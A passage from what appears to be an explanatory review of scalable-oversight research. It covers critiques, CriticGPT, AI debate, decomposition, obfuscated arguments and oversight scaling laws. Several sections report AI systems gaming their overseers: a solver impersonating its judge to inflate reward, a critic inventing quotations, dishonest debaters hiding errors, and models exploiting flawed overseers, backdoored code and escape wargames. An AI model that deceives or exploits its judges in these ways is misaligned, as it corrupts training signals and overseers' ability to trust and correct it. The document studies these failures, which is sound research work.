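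Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a more demanding reference driver, a model of a human who is never impaired and always watches the road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) compared this model with Waymo's software in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*. In simulations where the car had to respond to another road user's mistake, the reference driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. At least one in eight of these crashes was therefore avoidable even though the reference driver failed to avoid it.

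The researchers also estimated that the reference driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software reduced it by 93%. Scoring severity gives developers a reason to keep unavoidable crashes in training, because earlier braking can still make a collision less harmful. Even without a crash-free answer, such a scenario has a best achievable outcome, which is enough to calculate regret. Somebody still has to estimate that outcome, and using a human reference driver will set the standard too low wherever the car can do better.

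## Do critiques and debate help people judge what they cannot judge alone?

Restricting the generator leaves out scenarios that the supervisor cannot judge. Scalable oversight methods try to bring some of them back by giving the supervisor help from an AI model, often the one whose work is being judged. That model may be mistaken or misleading, so the supervisor has to work out which of its claims to trust.

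### Testing a method against experts

Nobody can measure whether such help works on questions that have no known answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends testing it on questions that experts can answer but that neither the model nor the participants supervising it can answer reliably. Cotra had proposed this design a year earlier under the name "sandwiching", because the model's ability falls between the participants' and the experts'. The participants use the oversight method to get the best answers they can. The experts take no part until the end, when they check how often the participants were right.

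Bowman and colleagues' own trial used published answer keys in place of experts. One group of participants answered specialized exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer each question about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each group answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 alone.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
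|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In Bowman and colleagues' study, people using the model beat the model alone by about ten points. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Bowman's older assistant made more mistakes, and perhaps more obvious ones, and participants could question it. They asked about each answer option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

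The trial was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well alone, since the design requires people who need help. When the remaining four participants' combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time. A developer using these answers as labels would have had no warning of those mistakes.

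### Pointing out the flaw

A critique is a more structured form of help: a written comment that identifies a flaw in an answer. Labelers who would not have found the flaw themselves may be able to confirm it once they know where to look.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to summarize passages and to criticize summaries. Some labelers looked for flaws on their own, while others also saw eight critiques from the model. To have known flaws to check against, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted in each. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

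The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid. The valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without it (73%), but labelers with help made more criticisms. They found 0.96 valid flaws per summary instead of 0.62. These figures imply that their invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

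Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. However, they found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognize flawed answers. A model can apparently recognize that an answer is flawed without being able to explain the flaw to the labeler.

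### CriticGPT

OpenAI later applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the programs and described each one. The researchers gave them access to an existing AI critic and asked for bugs that it would miss at least once in three attempts. The contractors were therefore searching for the critic's failures, but they knew what a correct critique should find because they had planted the bugs themselves. They then rated several critiques of each program, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors rated highly.

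CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs where ChatGPT had introduced the bugs itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its draft critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without it. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more imaginary ones. In training, a missed bug leads the labeler to approve faulty work, and an imaginary one can lead them to reject correct work. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best model.

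They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. If it had criticized half of the answers, the 24% would be 12% of the whole set. Reviewers may also have been too easily persuaded by some critiques. Even so, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that had passed human review, and a developer could use it to decide which labels to recheck first.

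McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they did not test this by training a model on the improved labels. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases while introducing consistent biases of its own, which a model could then learn.

### How a debate works

A single critique can be wrong, and the labeler may be unable to tell. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to say so. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a way to train AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A typical version works as follows:

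1. One model answers a question and argues for its answer.
2. A second model, or another copy of the first, argues against it.
3. They take turns replying, and each can focus on whatever seems weakest in the other's argument.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and training makes both models better at winning.

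Suppose the judge is the programmer who had to decide whether a patch would stop an online shop from swapping two customers' payments. The first debater argues that it will, because the program now locks the payment record while charging a customer. The second replies that the program unlocks the record before printing the receipt, so another customer's details could enter the record in between. The first answers that this doesn't matter, since the receipt uses a private copy of the details. The second points out that the program makes this copy on line 38 but unlocks the record on line 36.

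The programmer couldn't work out every way two payments might overlap, but can easily check which of two lines comes first. Debate relies on disagreements narrowing like this to something the judge can verify. It also relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose, but a dishonest debater may be able to hide an error by spreading it across an argument too long to check.

### Debates about a hidden text

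The first experiments with language, in 2022, found that short debates between people didn't help judges answer difficult questions about stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), where the debaters had read the story and the judge had not.

*Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Debaters could quote from them, and the judge could be sure the quotations were genuine. The experiment compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Consultancy stood in for RLHF, where the judge usually hears only from the model being evaluated. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time under either method.

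Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when skilled people debated, but not when copies of GPT-4 did. Khan, Hughes and colleagues then found in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024) that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, who again could not see the story. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, though one might expect a more persuasive single adviser to have the opposite effect.

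Part of this benefit came from the quotations, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A judge who can't see the story learns what it says from the debaters. When judges could read it themselves, the advantage of debate shrank. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

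The second kind of experiment looks more relevant to adversarial training, because the supervisor can usually see the whole scenario. But a reviewer with ten minutes to inspect a million lines of code is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. The hidden-text results suggest that debate could help this reviewer find the lines that matter. They are weaker evidence about whether debate would help a reviewer who has read those lines and doesn't understand them.

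The comparison with a single adviser also overstated debate's advantage, because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser is more useful when it defends the answer it would pick itself. Later experiments let the adviser choose which answer to defend.

### Human and AI judges with nothing hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on human judges without hiding a text from them. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. One group then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and chose again. Another group questioned a single adviser. The researchers also used AI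 models as judges.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who later discussed it | Debate | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant, but it overstates how well people judged. That group started below chance, so tossing a coin would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. With about 92 people, its 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The next group's result is more convincing. Across the two groups, about 61% of the judgments after reading a debate were correct, which is probably better than chance but still leaves nearly two in five labels wrong.

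Participants' confidence was some guide to which judgments to trust. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Combining several people's votes also helped, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not help.

Debate didn't reliably help the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that may have been chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a belief about the subject, debate tended to strengthen that belief whether or not it was true. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at correcting itself, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief.

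Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. They compared this with a version in which only the solver argued its case. The critic could agree with a correct solution, and the solver always defended its own answer, so neither had to argue for something it believed was false.

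Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it hardly changed. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken.

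Where debate did help, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A model trained on these verdicts would have a stronger incentive to produce correct solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement from a single independent critique, without running a full debate.

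Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, emphasizes instead that the judge itself must be capable enough. Either way, a developer can test a critic and judge on problems with known answers before relying on them, though the result may not carry over to a different kind of problem.

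Advisers can also help weak judges by cooperating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check, instead of trying to win. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. The debate about the payment patch relied on the same narrowing, but the collaborative method depends on the advisers' willingness to cooperate, whereas debate is supposed to work even if one of them is trying to mislead the judge.

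### Training on the judge's verdicts

Most of these experiments measured how well judges did, but debate was originally meant for training models. An early attempt to train debaters failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on questions about stories. It did not establish whether a model trained through debate would give better answers.

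The best evidence on that comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution and earned one minus the solver's reward. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

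Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to manipulate the judge. By 60% through training, nearly all of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap. The two-point gain is small and rests on only a few training runs. The stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

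The critic was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections were fair, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in detail.

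Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by allowing it fewer than fifty words and no private reasoning. The critic then began making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their models were not learning to exploit the judge. Replies may be most useful against a critic that has learned to mislead the judge.

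In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Knowing which solutions were correct was therefore not enough, because the judge also had to recognize a good argument. This is probably easier in mathematics, where an argument about a calculation often comes down to something the judge can check, while an argument about whether advice is wise may not.

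### Splitting the task into parts

Task decomposition replaces a question that is too big to judge with several smaller ones. To assess the payment patch, a reviewer could ask one copy of a model which parts of the program use the payment record and another whether each part locks it first, then combine their answers. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. They then use the improved model to answer the parts of a harder question, and repeat. Researchers have tested this approach much less than debate. Bowman and colleagues' participants asked about each answer option separately, a simple form of decomposition, and found it helpful. Kenton and colleagues had their solver divide its solutions into short numbered steps for the judge to check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than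 without the steps and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics. But they changed only how the solver presented its work, and no separate model answered or checked the parts.

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same principle to the supervisor's job. People train an assistant on a task they can evaluate, such as criticizing short programs, and use its help to evaluate a harder task. A model trained on the harder task can then help them evaluate one that is harder still. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of this process, and say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critique would work for it. Their results suggest a second step might be needed when people have no description of a known bug to compare a critique with. Without one, contractors agreed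 less about the critique's quality, and critics trained only on such ratings did much worse. A second assistant could help people judge the first one's critiques, but somebody would also have to be able to judge the second assistant.

### Use by AI companies

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. They offer no evidence beyond their own knowledge of the field, but the published experiments are consistent with the claim. CriticGPT is the closest to an exception because it found errors in real ChatGPT training data, but McAleese and colleagues do not report that OpenAI trained a released model on the corrected labels. Google DeepMind's debate training was also an experiment, on problems that already had answers. Companies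 publish few details about how they train commercial models, so some may use critiques or debate without saying so.

Researchers already get less formal help from AI reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. This gives them a critique but none of the safeguards that the experiments tested, such as an opponent rewarded for finding errors or a comparison with known answers.

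## Do oversight methods hold when the cases are chosen to defeat the judge?

Most experiments on critiques and debate use questions sampled from a fixed set, so they measure average-case reliability, which is how often the judge is right on questions like those. Adversarial training depends on worst-case reliability, which is how often the judge is right on the questions and answers that an optimizer selects. A method can greatly improve average-case reliability while leaving worst-case reliability almost unchanged.

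If the judge in a debate protocol approves a wrong answer on one question in 1,000, a trial on 100 random questions would show no such error about 90% of the time. A training run on 10,000 questions would include about ten of these errors, and each approved wrong answer would make similar answers more likely. This would happen even if the questions were not chosen to defeat the judge, and a generator that chose them for that purpose would make it worse.

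### A judge whose helper has weaknesses too

Gleave (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argues that scalable oversight cannot escape this problem. The argument comes from a research agenda for FAR AI, an AI safety organization, and has five steps:

1. Every machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task has weaknesses that a moderately well-funded attacker can find. As of 2023, the agenda knew of no exception, even among Go programs that play far better than people.
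2. Scalable oversight relies on such systems, since a reward model, critic or debater helps the person judge the model in training.
3. Training rewards the model for whatever the assisted judge approves. It therefore searches for the judge's weaknesses, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.
4. People can correct the helper only if they notice that something has gone wrong, and scalable oversight is meant for work that they can't judge alone.
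5. When a scenario defeats both the person and the helper, nothing is left to catch the error.

In Gleave's subjective ratings, the risk of a model exploiting its helper is high for both RLHF and scalable oversight, but only low to medium for training by imitation, because there the model gains nothing by misleading anyone.

Critics replied that a reward model only has to be accurate about the outputs the current model produces, not withstand every possible attack. If people keep rating fresh outputs and recognize the exploits among them, they can correct the reward model each time. A vulnerable reward model then requires extra human ratings, but the critics expected fewer to be needed as models improve.

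Both sides largely agreed that in ordinary RLHF, the model would at worst move from one exploit to the next and end up useless. They disagreed about how many ratings would be needed, a number that could grow exponentially if nearly every exploit needs its own correction. Developers could also return the model to its last saved version whenever people find an exploit, then retrain it with a corrected reward model. The final model would not have learned from the mistaken rewards people caught, but this method would take many more ratings.

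All of these replies assume that people can recognize an exploit, so they don't answer the last step of the argument. For scenarios that people can't judge, a better reply is to let the supervisor say "I don't know". Developers could train a helper that copies people's verdicts where those are reliable and abstains everywhere else, including on attempts to exploit it. Some labels would then be missing instead of wrong, and debate or decomposition might fill them in. Detecting an exploit is probably easier than resisting it, but it was still far from solved in 2023. People also won't abstain when they are confident in a misconception.

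### Overseers with known flaws

Researchers can search for cases where oversight fails by rewarding a model for deceiving its overseer. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes one such experiment, using a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a clue and a partner tries to pick the matching words.

Each game had six good words and four bad ones. A language model gave the clue, and a fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to it, stopping at the first bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed. A simulated overseer estimated this score to set the model's reward. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words, while a biased one considered all four but underrated how well two of them matched the clue.

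The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the overseer worked alone. In the second, the model advised the overseer by listing its target words, and the overseer decided whether the partner would guess them all. In the third, a critic also named bad words that the partner would guess before one of the targets, and the overseer only had to check those claims. Some runs added a bonus for earning more reward than a flawless overseer would have given.

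| Help for the overseer | Overseer's flaw | True score without bonus | True score with bonus for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| None | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| None | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Adviser | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Adviser | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The bonus exposed weaknesses that were only faintly visible in ordinary training. When the negligent overseer worked alone, the true score fell by more than a third, but the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00.

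Critiques protected the negligent overseer, who no longer had to look for bad words. They didn't help the biased overseer, who still had to compare two words and did so badly. The language model exploited this bias only to a limited extent. A simple search program exploited it much more by sampling possible clues and choosing the targets and critiques that earned the most reward. With critiques, the program's true score under the negligent overseer was 3.07 with or without the bonus. Under the biased overseer, the bonus lowered it from 2.25 to 1.16, and the overseer was right in only 13% of games.

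The two flaws contrast sharply because the researchers wrote the program so that each form of help either removed the faulty step or left it alone. People's weaknesses are harder to separate. Even so, the experiment suggests testing an oversight method by using the strongest available optimizer to attack the judgments the method leaves to people. If the experiment had used only the language model, critiques would have looked fairly safe for a biased overseer.

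### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate leaves the human judge with one small claim to assess, and relies on the debaters to find the claim that matters. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe arguments in which the honest debater can't find that claim. In debates between people about physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

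The simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding the two factors could take far more computation than either debater has. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it is prime, divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

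Exactly one of those 1,000 claims is false, and the honest debater knows this but can't tell which one. If the debate continues with a range picked at random, the dishonest debater will be right about it 99.9% of the time, and can divide it into 1,000 smaller ranges if anyone objects.

The honest debater can present the quick test along with a proof that it works. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain an error they can't locate. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other calls flawed, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

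Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, since the honest debater could probably explain why an error in the short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But they saw no comparable way to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart in the physics debates. Even the honest arguments had dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favor the right side.

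One remedy, having the debater write out its entire argument for a person or a trained checker to go through, may not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge can be impossibly long in a form a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can only support arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. A generator that favors cases with long, fragile justifications would presumably find many of these decisions.

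### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose new rules under which the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One debater, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, says how likely that answer is to be right.
2. The prover breaks the supporting argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
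3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, they reach a claim that a person can judge.
5. The prover earns a reward for errors and inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities, but only after correctly saying which way they were off. The estimator loses the same amount.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimator's probability is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, it is off by about one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

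The theory guarantees that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable. It also guarantees that some estimator with moderately more computing power can keep the average reward of a prover that gives wrong answers below that minimum, even if the arguments are obfuscated. Developers could then use the prover's reward to tell whether training had worked.

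Stability measures how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*. A chain of ten necessary steps has a *ρ* of 10, because changing any one of them breaks it. A review in which two-thirds of studies favor a drug has a *ρ* of 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the method can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

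For an argument that branches through *d* levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), and a prover that is right on a share *a* of questions can earn at most *a*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) plus a margin *η*. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, when the last round alone can be worth up to 1. The margin has to be smaller still, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/*η*². That bound also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step, so increasing *q* from three to ten multiplies this factor by about two million. The method therefore suits arguments that divide into a few robust parts at a time. (An early version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

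The second guarantee covers every strategy the prover might use, but it holds only on average over questions from one fixed source. The estimator that enforces it depends on both the prover and that source, so it may need retraining when a generator moves to new kinds of question. If the estimator failed on a rare kind of question, the average would hardly change.

### Counting the person's mistakes

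Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the person's final judgment as correct by definition, as earlier theories of debate do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows the person to be wrong. In its model, a person tests a language model's claim with a series of small checks, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

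Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake. It then passes one check with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and *n* checks with that probability raised to the power *n*. A true claim passes all *n* with a probability of at least *cⁿ*, assuming that the language model always supplies what the person needs. With *q* at 50%, the limits are as follows:

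| Number of checks | Checks performed correctly (*c*) | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.2% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 90% |

Later checks tend to catch the person's mistakes about false claims, but a single mistake can lead to the rejection of a true one, so the risk of wrongly rejecting it grows with each check. In training, this would replace many false positives with false negatives, which usually do less damage.

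Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person has to check a claimed product of two tables of numbers. Redoing the multiplication is an exact test, but it is laborious, and they assume the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The person could therefore accept up to 6.2% of false claims. Five quick randomized checks take the same total effort but lower that limit to 3.3%, and they still accept at least 91% of true claims. These numbers depend on assumptions about how hard each task is, and if the full multiplication were moderately easier, it would meet the same targets.

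Randomized checks work well here because an incorrect product fails each one at least half the time. An argument with one bad step in 100 is much harder to test this way. A randomly chosen step exposes the flaw only 1% of the time, so it would take about 300 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the argument below 5%, while checking every step once would take 100. Allowing for human error does not help solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

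The value of *c* also has to hold for anything the language model writes. If an adversary finds a kind of check that the person always gets wrong, *c* falls to zero for that check, and passing it any number of times proves nothing. Zhang and colleagues leave whoever applies the method to justify the value of *c* for that application. Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they don't show how high *c* would be for people on ordinary or adversarial claims.

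### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

A reliable judge guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but training may not find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a theory of debate should be about learning. Earlier theories assume that an AI's main advantage is computing power. Lechner and colleagues think it more likely that AI systems will outperform people by learning facts about the world that people haven't.

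In Lechner and colleagues' model, two debaters receive a series of questions without knowing exactly how the judge reaches a verdict. After each debate they see the verdict, but never the true answer. If the judge makes no mistakes, the debaters might make at most *d* mistakes on a given problem before they learn it. The researchers then ask what happens if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each question, *k* wrong answers add roughly *k* mistakes. In debate, the total grows in proportion to *k* × *d* for some problems. With 100 wrong verdicts and a *d* of 20, that means on the order of 2,000 mistakes instead of a little over 100, although the theory doesn't give exact figures. A judge with a small error rate could therefore leave the model with a much larger one, however long training continued. The debaters never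 see the right answer, which presumably makes it hard for them to tell which verdicts to distrust.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time indefinitely, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. This is a reason to study cooperative training, even though it relies on the debaters' good faith. All of these results concern specially constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often such problems would arise for neural networks, though an adversarial generator could plausibly make them more common.

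### As the model pulls ahead of its overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player whose score is *D* points below its opponent's wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They used a public ranking of chatbots to measure the models' general ability.

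From the results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

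Debate did best by far, but a judge picking between two sides at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but the chain fails if any step fails. Suppose both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together, while four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each but only 52% together, so adding steps eventually lowers the chain's chance of success.

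In debate, more capable judges did better, while stronger debaters had no clear effect. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The overseer was no less likely to spot a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

No people served as overseers, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to them. The attackers followed instructions and had not been trained against the overseers they faced. With such training, they would probably win more often. In Codenames, the bonus for deception likewise did more damage when a search program optimized for it.

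### Situations too strange for human judgment

All of these methods assume that the person making the final judgment can tell right from wrong if the question is simple enough. In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, questioned that assumption. Machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI system that was trying to help might put people in situations so new that their value judgments would be essentially random. While trying to learn what they wanted, it might also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

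More time or better evidence might not help a person in that position. In the payment example, a reviewer who approves a faulty patch makes a mistake that customers will eventually notice. If an argument has changed what the reviewer values, later events may never reveal the error, and other people who hear the argument may agree with it.

Christiano has proposed two ways to make human judgment, and AI systems that imitate it, more dependable. One of them, reliability amplification, aims to make occasional failures rarer, for instance by combining several independent decisions. Combining decisions can't help when an input misleads everyone making them.

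Security amplification tries to make inputs that defeat the judge harder to find. One version divides a case among many people, or models imitating them, so that each sees only a small piece. A long manipulative argument would then never reach anyone intact, and an attacker would have far fewer messages to choose from.

People may need to see the whole case to judge it well. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Dividing a case also doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because almost every piece of it is sound.

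Gleave warns that a bad answer to one piece can also spread to the rest when people combine the results. The agenda nevertheless describes this approach as somewhat safer than ordinary scalable oversight when the model learns by imitation. A model that divides up its own question has an incentive to avoid subquestions likely to produce bad answers, but the adversarial generator that chooses the question has the opposite incentive.

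## Can a model learn the hard cases from supervision on easy ones?

Critiques, debate and decomposition are meant to help a supervisor label cases they couldn't judge alone. Developers could instead train the model only on cases the supervisor can judge unaided, and rely on it to apply the same rule to the hard ones. The programmer who reviews the coding assistant's patches would label only repairs to short, simple programs. The assistant would then apply the same standard to payment software that the programmer can't follow.

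The labels don't guarantee that the assistant will learn the intended standard, because "the patch removes the fault" and "the patch passes a few test runs" may fit the easy cases equally well. The proposal depends on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, having already given the assistant a concept of a working repair. If it has, a few labels only need to identify that concept as the standard.

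### A small model as the teacher

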